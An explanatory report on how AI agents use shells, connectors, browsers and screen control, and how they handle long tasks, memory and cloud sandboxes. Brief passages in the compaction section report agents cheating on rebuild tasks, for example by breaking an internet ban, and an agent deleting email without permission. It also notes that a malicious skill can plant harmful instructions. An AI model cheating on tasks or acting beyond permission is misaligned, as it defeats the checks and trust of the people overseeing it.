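*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the training of Qwen3-4B with the original harness and a different learning algorithm. The model's average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 51.9% to 70.2%. This supports the claim that the method teaches a small model to work with files. The held-back tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the skill transfers to mathematics or chemistry. The replication is also not fully independent, because both teams include Microsoft researchers.

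### Internet access and newer models

The models in the main experiment could use the internet, where they might have found the answers to published test questions. Cheng and colleagues reworded the questions and read a sample of the runs to guard against this. Repeating the tests offline would show more clearly how much the models gained from calculation alone.

What counts as looking up the answer can also be unclear. In a demonstration video by Cheng and colleagues, the agent has to identify the structure that matches a chemical name, and it does so by downloading software for PubChem, a public database of compounds. A chemist at work might do the same, but if the question is meant to test chemical knowledge, it mostly measures whether the model can find the right database.

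All the scored questions were short and had answers that a program or another model could grade. An employee's task is often vaguer and may involve several documents and a colleague who has to approve the result. A higher score in mathematics is weak evidence that an agent can do that kind of work.

Newer models have also overtaken those in the experiment. GPT-5 with a computer scored close to the maximum on the mathematics test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the far harder FrontierMath Tier 4. No one appears to have repeated the full comparison with current models, but tools still help some recent ones. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 42.7% to 60.0% with tools, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Neither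 pair of scores separates the effect of running code from that of searching the web.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, tested a different benefit by giving audio and video tasks to agents whose models could take in only text and images. The agents used ordinary media software to transcribe speech and extract individual frames. On one test, OmniGAIA, an agent running on GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, compared with 66.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processes audio and video directly. On long videos, Gemini scored 69.0%, compared with 60.0% for the best agent, which ran on an open model the researchers had trained for such tasks. Extracting frames, transcribing speech and searching the web were the steps most clearly associated with success. The agents also wrote many Python programs of their own, with mixed results.

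## How agents use screens, browsers and application connections

A shell is enough for competition mathematics and long documents, but much office work takes place in software that doesn't accept typed commands. Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a table for eight on Thursday, December 17, at 7 p.m., at a restaurant that takes bookings through an online reservation service. The agent could try to reach that service in four ways.

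| Route | What the model receives | What the model sends | Speed and cost | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Printed text, errors, an exit code | A command | Fast, and cheap if the output is short | Files, and programs that accept commands | The command runs but does the wrong thing |
| Connector | Data from the service | A function name and its inputs | Often seconds | Only services with a connector, and only the functions it includes | A function or a piece of information is missing |
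| Web page as text | A list of the page's elements, each with a reference | An action and a reference | Often cheaper than a screenshot, though long pages cost more | Most ordinary web pages | The text leaves out part of the page |
| Screen control | A screenshot | Clicks at coordinates, and keystrokes | Usually the slowest and most expensive | Almost anything on the display | The click lands in the wrong place |

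The agent can book the dinner through the shell only if the reservation service has an interface for other programs and lets the agent use it. Even then, the model has to work out how to write the request, whereas a connector has the request format built in.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The developer of a connector turns some of a service's functions into tools that the model can call. A connector for the reservation service might offer two:

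```
find_tables(restaurant, date, time, guests)
    returns: 18:30, 19:00, 20:45

book_table(restaurant, date, time, guests, name)
    returns: confirmed, booking number 7K2F
```

The model writes two short tool calls and gets back a few words each time.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Without a common standard, connecting five agent products to forty services could take 200 pieces of software, one for each pairing. With MCP, each product needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of 45.

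An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to the service and runs either on the user's computer or online. The client is part of the harness. When it connects to the server, it requests a list of the available tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The harness adds this list to the model's input. When the model calls `find_tables`, the client passes the call to the server, the server queries the reservation service, and the result returns by the same route. The model handles this like any other tool call.

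Tool descriptions take up room in the context window before the agent does anything. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the 17 tools for screen control add about 4,500 tokens to a request, or about 265 per tool. At that rate, ten connectors with twenty tools each would need more than 50,000 tokens. Some harnesses therefore load descriptions only when the model needs them.

MCP standardizes how a model connects to tools of almost any kind. For example, the browser automation project Playwright has an MCP server that lets a model operate web pages. Its developers recommend the server mainly for long or exploratory work, where a continuous browser session is worth the extra tokens.

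### Web pages as text

If the reservation service has no connector, the agent can open its website, often without looking at it. Browsers produce a text description of each page, called the accessibility tree, for assistive software such as the screen readers that blind people use. The tree gives the role, name, value and state of the page's elements, as Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree* explains. Part of the booking page might reach the model like this:

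```
heading "Reserve a table"
textbox "Date" value "2026-12-10" [ref_3]
combobox "Guests" value "2" [ref_4]
button "19:00, terrace" [ref_5]
button "20:45, dining room" [ref_6]
button "Continue" disabled [ref_7]
```

The harness adds the references in brackets. To choose the later time, the model sends a click on `ref_6`, and the harness finds the matching element and clicks it. The model can also set the number of guests without opening the menu. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends using references where possible because they still work after the layout shifts, when a click at fixed coordinates might hit something else.

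References to page elements expire when the page changes substantially. If the model uses an expired reference, the harness should return an error so that the model reads the page again. Playwright does this, and most of its tools also return a new description of the page after each action.

The tree often omits anything a site draws as a single picture, such as a seating plan, and forms embedded from another company's site. Some developers also leave buttons without names, which makes the buttons as hard for an agent to use as for a blind person. Desktop applications can provide similar descriptions, but Murdza found in *How I taught an AI to use a computer* that support tended to be worse on Linux than on macOS or Windows.

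Anthropic says that reading a typical page as text often takes fewer tokens than a screenshot. But long pages can take more. Anthropic tells developers to cut the text off at 50,000 characters, which is about 12,500 tokens at four characters per token, more than four large screenshots. The model can limit the text to buttons and fields, or to one part of the page.

Anthropic says in *Build production agents with computer use* that page structure makes agents more reliable than pixels alone, but gives no figures. The browser study in the section on the agent loop also suggests this, since its text-reading agents rarely failed for lack of a way to act.

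### Screen control step by step

Some software has neither a connector nor a usable text description, so the agent has to work from the display. A single click takes five steps:

1. The harness captures the display and sends it to the model as an image. If the image is over the model's size limit, the harness shrinks it first.
2. The model finds the element it needs, such as the date field.
3. The model writes a tool call with an action and a position. A left click at (640, 60) means 640 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 60 from the top.
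4. The harness converts the position to the real display and performs the click. If the display is 2560 pixels wide and the screenshot 1280, the click goes to (1280, 120).
5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the model checks whether the calendar has opened.

Step 4 causes many problems. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), clicks miss at high resolutions mainly because the image the model sees differs in size from the one the harness assumes. Shrinking the screenshot also removes detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is only about five pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 screenshot.

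The model can zoom in on small elements by asking the harness for one region of the display at full resolution. Keyboard shortcuts can replace some clicks, and Anthropic suggests them for dropdown menus and scrollbars. Anthropic also warns that complex spreadsheet work may take several attempts.

Current Claude models can request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails. Anthropic quotes a customer in healthcare and insurance software whose longest claims workflow dropped from 32 minutes to 13 with the new version of the tool, and whose cost per task fell by about 30%.

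However, a harness can't detect that a click has landed on the wrong field. It returns "OK", and the next action might then type a date into the box for the customer's name. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action has worked, and suggests telling it to check a screenshot after every step. These checks use up some of the time saved.

### What fifty screenshots cost

According to Anthropic's *Vision*, an image currently takes one token for each block of 28 × 28 pixels, with partial blocks rounded up. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot is 69 blocks wide and 39 high, so it takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens.

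A task with 50 steps and one screenshot per step produces 50 × 2,691 = 134,550 image tokens. Because the record is resent every round, the model receives the first screenshot 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on. The total is 2,691 × (50 + 49 + ... + 1) = 2,691 × 1,275, or about 3.4 million tokens. The table uses Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens.

| How the harness handles screenshots | Image tokens | Cost without caching |
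|---|---|---|
| Sends each one once | 134,550 | $0.54 |
| Resends all earlier ones every round | 3,431,025 | $13.72 |
| Keeps only the latest three | 395,577 | $1.58 |
| Runs five actions per round, resends all ten screenshots | 148,005 | $0.59 |

These amounts exclude text and the model's output. Caching would reduce the $13.72 considerably, but deleting old screenshots makes caching less effective. Anthropic therefore suggests deleting them in batches, for example every 25 rounds, and for its newest models it recommends letting its servers delete them.

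Smaller screenshots use fewer tokens. At 1280 × 720, each one takes 1,196, less than half as many, but small text and icons are harder to read. OpenAI's token counts are similar. Its *Image input token and cost calculator* shows 1,229 tokens for a 1024 × 1024 image, compared with 1,369 under Anthropic's formula.

### How models learn to find a button

Researchers call step 2 grounding. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the calendar", and has to return a position inside the right element. Murdza, who built an early open-source agent, found that ordinary image recognition software could recognize text and some icons but couldn't tell a text field from a button. Murdza ended up using three models: one looked at the screen and decided what to do, another turned the decision into a tool call, and a third, OS-Atlas, found the place to click.

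Training a model to locate elements on a screen usually begins with a large collection of screenshots in which a person or another model has marked the elements. The model learns to produce the marked position from the screenshot and an instruction. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) represents positions as tokens numbered from 0 to 999 across the image. On a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide, consecutive numbers are about two pixels apart, which is precise enough for most checkboxes.

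Reinforcement learning often follows. The model makes several attempts at the same instruction, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and two of eight attempts hit the button. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6. Training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts hit, or all miss, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that example. Yu and colleagues' reward for pointing tasks also covers the number of points, their labels and the format of the answer.

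The second stage needs relatively little data. *GroundGUI* (2026) used 12,000 examples for it, and *BiGrounder* (2026) used 10,000 after 100,000 in the first stage. But more training of this kind doesn't always help much. The BiGrounder method raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a common test of grounding, from 65.2% to only 65.7%.

### How accurately models click

ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether models can locate small, closely spaced targets in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. It has 1,581 examples from 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Scores have risen quickly. Published results listed in *MHVF* (2026) range from 31.0%, for a method built on OS-Atlas, to 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the image in stages. Small models can compete with much larger ones on a broader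 range of tasks that involve locating objects, text and screen elements in images. Across 30 such tests, Yu and colleagues report an average of 72.4% for their model with four billion parameters and 71.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

Icons have been harder for models than text. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) had models examine promising regions of the screenshot more closely before answering. This raised one model's accuracy on icons, that of Qwen3-VL, from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software and from 14.1% to 40.6% in computer-aided design. Anthropic had found that cutting screenshots into tiles didn't improve clicking. The newer method may work better because it looks where the target is likely to be instead of dividing the screen arbitrarily.

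The top ScreenSpot-Pro score in that table, 87.9%, would be low for an agent that could not correct its mistakes. If each click independently had that chance of success, the agent would make ten clicks without a miss only about 28% of the time. Real agents should do better because most buttons are larger than those in the test and the next screenshot often reveals a miss. But in ScreenSpot-Pro the model is given a target to find, whereas an agent has to choose its own. Whole-task tests such as OSWorld measure choosing and finding targets together.

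*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

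Some of that concentration reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them came with an image and the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. The test is also weak evidence about agents, because the models answered in one reply without tools and could not zoom in or try again.

Anthropic saw a similar limit to the benefit of extra reasoning in screen control. Its Claude 4.6 models were no more accurate at the maximum reasoning setting than at the high one, though the newer Opus 4.7 scored best at the maximum.

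### Where the booking can go wrong

Booking the dinner through the connector takes two calls. The agent calls `find_tables`, which returns three available times, and then books a table for eight people at 7 p.m. The website shows that this table is on the terrace, but the connector returns only times. The agent therefore books an outdoor table in December and reports success, with a valid booking number.

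Other failures are easier to notice. The restaurant may not use the service, or it may require a deposit for a group of eight, which the connector can't pay. If the connection drops during the second call, the agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and repeating the call might reserve a second table. A good connector would let the agent list existing bookings so it could check before trying again.

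An agent using the screen can see the word "terrace", but it needs a dozen or more actions to make the booking. It opens the calendar and tries to click December 17. If it clicks one row too low, it selects December 24, which is also a Thursday, so checking the weekday won't catch the error.

The menu for the number of guests may not show up in the agent's screenshots. Anthropic notes that some dropdown menus belong to the operating system, so a screenshot of the browser page doesn't include them. When the agent clicks to open one, the next screenshot looks unchanged, and a second click may close the menu. If the agent infers that the menu is open, it could choose the number with the keyboard instead.

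Reading the page as text avoids both problems. The agent can set the guests field to 8, check that the date reads 2026-12-17, and see which tables are outdoors. But restaurants often embed a reservation form from another company's site, and the page text may leave it out. The agent would then have to go back to screenshots for the form.

### How products choose a route

Claude Cowork tries the more precise methods first. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it uses a connector if one is available, then a browser, and controls the screen only if neither will work. Anthropic says that fetching Slack messages through a connector takes seconds, while using the screen takes much longer and is more prone to error. This order is sensible for most tasks, but in the booking example it would lead to the terrace unless Claude also checked the website.

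In OpenAI's Codex, the user can name an application or let the model pick one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*.

On August 26, 2026, Anthropic added a browser to Cowork's desktop application. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes it as a way to fill in forms, copy numbers from dashboards and use portals that have no connector. The browser opens in a panel beside the task and is separate from the one the employee normally uses. It has no access to the employee's tabs, and it can use existing logins only if the employee imports them.

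Claude can also work in the employee's own Chrome browser through an extension. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* recommends this when the work is on a page that is already open. Claude uses the preferred browser by default. If that browser isn't available, Claude switches to the other one, but it asks first if the employee requested a particular browser by name.

Claude Cowork's built-in browser runs on the employee's computer even though the session runs in the cloud, so Claude can use the browser only while the desktop application is open and online. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* notes that OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT Work a browser that runs in the cloud.

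Screen control is less useful if the user has to stop working while the agent moves the pointer. In April 2026, OpenAI gave Codex its own cursor on the Mac, so it could operate applications in the background. Several agents could work this way at once while the user did something else.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* that Claude gained a similar feature in September. It works in background windows on macOS 15 or later. Claude generally waits for the user to stop typing before it uses the keyboard, and it asks permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. The employee can keep writing email while Claude clicks through the booking form, but the Mac has to stay awake with the Claude application open.

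## How agents keep long tasks going

Every command and result adds to the agent's record, so a task that takes hours can outgrow the context window. Even a short research task can nearly fill it. In the Anthropic tutorial *Context engineering* (He, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each on organisms used in aging research, took notes, and wrote a comparison. By the model's fifth and last reply, its input had grown to 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from the eight documents. A model with a 200,000-token window would have had to stop partway through.

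A larger window postpones the problem but raises the cost, since the harness resends the record every round. Models also become less accurate as their input grows, even when it contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier research that measured accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%. It can therefore make sense to shorten the record well before the window is full.

### Compaction

Harnesses typically start compaction when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far. It then replaces the old record with the summary and continues the loop. In the aging example, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the text of all eight files.

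*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summarizing usually shortens the context by 90% to 99%, and warns that the model may keep different details each time. If the summary also covers the latest steps, the agent may have to rediscover what it has just learned. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains how developers can keep the last few turns word for word, or let the server write the summary in the background while the agent works. They can also write their own summary prompt, but it replaces the default one, so if they ask only for figures, the summary might leave out the next steps.

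According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's service carries over an encrypted summary and the most valuable parts of the old record. The encryption presumably makes it hard for developers to check what was kept. OpenAI trains its models to write these summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a way to train this skill with reinforcement learning, by having the model practice continuing from its own summaries.

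Clearing old tool results takes less compute than summarizing the conversation. The harness replaces each result with a short placeholder but keeps the tool call, so the model can still see which file it opened and can open it again. This doesn't shorten the rest of the conversation, and the agent can't always get the same result twice, since a web page, for example, may have changed.

### What summaries lose

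The summary in the aging example contained all three main facts that He looked for, but none of three figures from the documents' appendix tables. The check was crude because it searched for strings such as "18" and "60", which could easily have appeared for another reason.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could still finish their work after compaction. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, and had a model compress the record to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had taken from that point. Across the twelve models that wrote summaries, agents finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5, they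 finished 68.5%.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average length of full record | Average success after compaction | Success with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 96 | 8,800 tokens | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| Web research | 79 | 35,300 tokens | 43.2% | 62.0% |
| Workspace tasks with files and tools | 25 | 122,800 tokens | 32.0% | 40.0% |

Coding agents did better when they were interrupted later, with their success rate rising from 64.0% at the first stopping point to 86.1% at the last, while the rate for web research fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. A coding agent can find much of its progress in the files it has changed, but a research agent's findings are mostly in the record. Coding agents finished 71.9% of the tasks from the last stopping point even without a summary.

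Agents repeated finished work more often when a summary left out something critical. Some summaries also presented a guess as fact. This error appeared in 56.7% of the failed runs that ended early and 46.0% of those that used up their actions.

The test is harsh because an agent that repeats work to recover a lost fact can easily run out of actions. Most of the records would also have fit in a modern context window without compaction.

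Salle and colleagues found smaller effects when agents had six to ten hours to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs or train small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the record at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. None of four other methods, including one that also saved the full record to a file, clearly beat a plain summary by the model doing the task. Using a cheaper model for the summaries sometimes lowered scores. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 59% to 43% when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries. The agents had time to reread their files, which probably explains much of the difference from *CompAct-Bench*, though the study covered only a few tasks of each kind.

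Agents can't recover instructions by rereading files if those instructions appear only in the conversation. The prompt for rebuilding programs contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the harness's prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The omissions don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

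Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' requirements for the product, but more than a third of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, added standing instructions to records, most of them about 100,000 tokens long, and had models summarize them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. In a separate experiment, this kind of loss led an agent to delete email without permission. Current products probably do better, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were small and many of the records were unrelated conversations joined together. More than 90% of the instructions survived when a separate step extracted them and added them to the summary.

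### Notes and memory

An agent can also preserve information by writing it to a file. During a long task, it might keep a plan there and mark each step when it is done. After compaction, it can read the file and continue where it left off.

Files matter even more between sessions, because a new session normally starts with an empty record. The harness has to load the old notes or tell the model to look for them. Anthropic's memory tool adds an instruction to check the notes folder before doing anything else. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its notes at the start of a session, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. It has a separate file for user-written rules.

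In another part of the aging tutorial, an agent read four of the documents and saved a note of about 3,000 tokens. In a second session, the agent had to compare all eight organisms. With the note, it opened only the four remaining documents, and its input peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without the note, it read all eight, and its input reached 333,977 tokens. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparisons were not graded, so the test shows how much less the agent read with the note, but not how good its comparison was. If the note was missing a figure, the agent would have had to reopen the document. An agent that saves a wrong figure may also use it for months.

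### Skills

Notes mostly record what an agent has learned or done, while a skill explains how to do a type of task. Without one, Xu and colleagues write, an agent has to work out the same procedure every time, and its results vary. A skill for a weekly sales report might look like this:

```
weekly-report/
    SKILL.md         name, description and instructions
    totals.py        a program that calculates the totals
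    template.docx    the layout of the report
```

OpenAI's service loads it in stages:

1. Before the task begins, the service copies the folder into the container. It gives the model only the skill's name, description and location.
2. If the skill seems relevant, the model opens `SKILL.md` with a shell command and reads the instructions.
3. When the instructions call for a script, the model runs it. The script's output enters the context window, but its code doesn't have to.

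This order saves a lot of space. Suppose an agent has 50 skills, each with a 60-token description and 2,000 tokens of instructions. The descriptions take up 3,000 tokens, whereas loading all the instructions would take 100,000. But the model may never open a useful skill if its description is vague.

Xu and colleagues give no figures for how much skills improve results. Skills have to come from a trustworthy source, since a malicious skill can give the agent harmful instructions.

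### Helper agents

An agent can also hand part of a task to a helper, often called a subagent, that has its own context window. The main agent writes an assignment, and the harness starts a second loop for the helper. In the simplest design, the helper sees only that assignment, so the main agent has to include every fact and rule the helper will need. The helper may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026). The summary keeps the main agent's record short, but the main agent can't see what the helper left out.

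In principle, helpers can also save tokens. The hundred-round task in the section on the agent loop used about five million input tokens. Four helpers working for 25 rounds each would use about 1.3 million in total. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that splitting a task doesn't increase this total if only one step in the first part feeds into the second. The proof assumes that someone knows all the steps in advance, but in practice the agent has to guess where to divide the task, and helpers may repeat each other's work.

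Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing helper systems and one of their own, which tries to divide a task only where the parts are nearly independent. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Test | One agent | Three existing helper systems | Yuan and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Building software | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
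| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

Helpers mostly raised scores on research and everyday tasks, which are easier to divide, and lowered them on the other two. For research reports, the new system used slightly fewer input tokens than one agent did, but 25 million output tokens compared with 9 million. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising the limit from four agents to six lowered the score on everyday tasks from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled the input tokens.

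In 2025 Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system had outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, a figure repeated in *Context Engineering*. In coding, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found no advantage for subagents at equal cost. A team of agents all using the same model outperformed a single agent only after spending about four times the single agent's average cost. The team did slightly better in runs of similar duration, so subagents may be worth paying for when time is short.

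How an agent divides its work also matters. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents set up a server for a language model and tried to earn as much as possible per hour of chip time. Neither agent used helpers when they were optional. When the researchers required them, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. These appear to be single runs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

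Agents can delegate often without scoring higher. On the accounting tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 used helpers in 89% of its runs but scored 0.8 points lower than it did with a simpler harness.

### Schedules and triggers

An always-on agent may have nothing to do for hours, and its model doesn't have to run during that time. The harness stores the schedule and notes, and restarts the loop when there is work. In April 2026, OpenAI let Codex schedule its own future work and continue a task days or weeks later. Codex can return to an earlier conversation instead of starting with an empty record.

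A trigger starts the loop when something happens, such as an email arriving. Either the email service notifies the harness or the harness checks for new mail every few minutes. The harness then gives the model the email and any saved instructions for handling it.

The harness can start the loop from time to time and ask the model to look for useful work that no one has requested. Codex, for example, can find unanswered comments in Google Docs, gather background from Slack and Notion, and suggest what the user should do first. All of this requires a computer that stays on or that the harness can start when needed.

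### One week of a recurring task

Suppose an employee wants a sales report every Friday and has told the agent never to send it without approval. One week might go like this:

| Day | What starts the agent | What the agent does | What it needs from earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The schedule | Downloads the new sales figures, finds that one shop's are missing, and writes to the shop's manager | The report skill and the last date covered |
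| Tuesday | The manager's reply | Adds the missing figures to the database | Its question to the manager and Monday's data |
| Wednesday | A message from the employee | Starts subtracting returns from sales, as the employee wants it to do from now on | The database and the skill, which it has to update |
| Thursday | The schedule | Writes the report, with one compaction along the way | Wednesday's change and the rule about approval |
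| Friday | The employee's approval | Sends the report and records that it has done so | The version the employee approved |

If the agent keeps Wednesday's change only in the conversation, the change could be lost during Thursday's compaction, or the following Monday if the agent starts a new session. The report would still look normal, but its totals would be too high. Friday's record keeps the agent from sending the report twice. If the connection drops during sending, the agent should check the sent mail before trying again.

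Summaries often omit instructions like the approval rule. The employee could put the rule in a file that the harness loads in every session, but the model might still fail to follow it. A safer option would be to have the harness block the email until the employee approves it.

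## Where the agent's computer runs and what isolates it

An agent scheduled to start the weekly sales report on Monday morning can't start on time if its commands run on an employee's laptop and the laptop is closed. Running the commands in a data center avoids this delay, but the agent still has to get any files it needs from the laptop.

### Three locations

When people call an agent "local" or "in the cloud", they may be referring to where the model runs, where commands run, or where the user's files are. The model usually runs in a data center, because the strongest models need far more computing power than a laptop has. The other two locations vary by product.

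An agent can run its commands on an employee's laptop and still send private material elsewhere. When the agent reads a contract, for example, the harness sends the text to the company that runs the model. Anthropic offers businesses a version of its desktop application that stores conversations only on the local machine, but even this version sends prompts, files and command output to the model service that the business has chosen. To keep all of this data on their own hardware, a user would also have to run an open-weight model there.

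When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, tasks started on the web or a phone ran in the cloud, while the desktop application kept its own conversations on the user's computer. At first, the cloud tasks did not appear in the desktop application. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's attempt to explain the difference and judged it unsuccessful.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where commands run | Where the user's files are | If the laptop is closed |
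|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's usual setup | The model provider's servers | Directly on the laptop | On the laptop | Work stops |
| Cowork's original design | Anthropic's servers | In a virtual machine on the laptop | On the laptop, with chosen folders visible to the virtual machine | Work stops |
| Cowork on individual plans since October 2026 | Anthropic's servers | In a temporary cloud sandbox | On the laptop, with copies in the sandbox as needed | Work continues without access to the laptop |
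| An OpenAI dot | OpenAI's servers | On the dot's cloud computer, or on the laptop with permission | On either computer and in connected applications | Work continues in the cloud |

In OpenClaw's usual setup, the agent can use the programs and files already on the user's laptop, without anyone having to copy them. But its commands run with the user's permissions, so a mistaken command can delete any file the user could, including family photographs.

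The agent also stops when the laptop goes to sleep. In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk about OpenAI's agent infrastructure, Bhardwaj (2026) showed a picture of a laptop with its lid held open to prevent this. Other OpenClaw users rent a server or a Mac mini in a data center. A rented machine also keeps the agent away from the owner's personal files, unless the owner copies them there or gives the agent access to the accounts that hold them.

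### Cowork's move to the cloud

Anthropic built Cowork for people who could not be expected to judge whether a shell command was safe. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, the company therefore wanted a fixed boundary that did not depend on the user's approval. The first version ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer and had access only to the folders the user had selected and one with Claude's own settings. The user could make a folder read-only, allow all changes, or allow changes except deletions.

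At first, the harness ran inside the virtual machine too, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only the commands inside. Claude could then talk to the user and help find the fault even when the machine didn't start. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security. But the harness now read and wrote files directly on the laptop, so the application's own permission checks, rather than the virtual machine, restricted those actions. Anthropic also moved out the connector programs that run on the user's computer, partly because some need to reach other local software.

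The virtual machine used a lot of the laptop's resources. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found a 10 GB disk image on a Mac and a configuration with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, which would be half the total on a laptop with 8 GB.

Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic wrote that users liked what Cowork could do but disliked that its virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and slowed things down (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). They also disliked having their work stop when they closed the laptop.

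Anthropic began offering cloud sessions for Claude Cowork in July 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. Max subscribers got them first. The cloud became the default for the new version, but Anthropic still supported local sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*.

On October 6, Anthropic stopped letting individual subscribers choose where new Claude Cowork tasks run. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans now run in the cloud, and users cannot switch back. Tasks already started on users' computers stayed there, while scheduled tasks moved to the cloud automatically. Anthropic directs users who want to run new tasks locally to Claude Code, and provides a way to transfer old tasks. For business customers, existing desktop installations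 can still run local sessions, and an organization can turn cloud sessions off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which shares nothing with other sessions. If the sales figures are in a file on the employee's laptop, the work goes like this:

1. Anthropic creates a sandbox when the session starts.
2. The agent requests `sales.csv`, and Anthropic's service passes the request to the desktop application on the laptop.
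3. The application checks that the file is in a folder the employee has connected and that the employee's permissions allow the action.
4. The application sends a copy of that file, and the agent runs its commands on the copy.
5. The agent saves the finished report to the employee's account, or to the connected folder through the desktop application.
6. Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends.

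If the employee closes the laptop after step 4, the agent can finish the report but cannot save it to the folder. If the laptop is closed from the start, the agent never gets the figures. A task started from a phone cannot use the laptop's folders even when the desktop application is open, unless it is a scheduled task.

The move also means that more data leaves the laptop. In the earlier example, the model received only a few sample rows of the 50,000-row sales table and the results of its queries. Cowork's original design ran those queries on the laptop, so the rest of the table could stay there. In the cloud version, the whole file goes to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says it deletes the copy when the user deletes the session, subject to its retention rules. The transfer also takes time, and Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* warns that very large files or large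 numbers of files may be slower.

### The computers that dots use

A dot keeps its cloud computer from one task to the next. Riley reported that GPT-6 Astra powers the dots and that they can reach more than 4,000 applications through plugins. A dot can work on several projects at once. Its owner can start a project in ChatGPT and hand it to a team in Slack without explaining it again, because the dot keeps the context.

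If an owner also lets a dot work on their laptop, the cloud computer no longer isolates it from the laptop's files. The permissions the owner has granted determine what the dot can do there.

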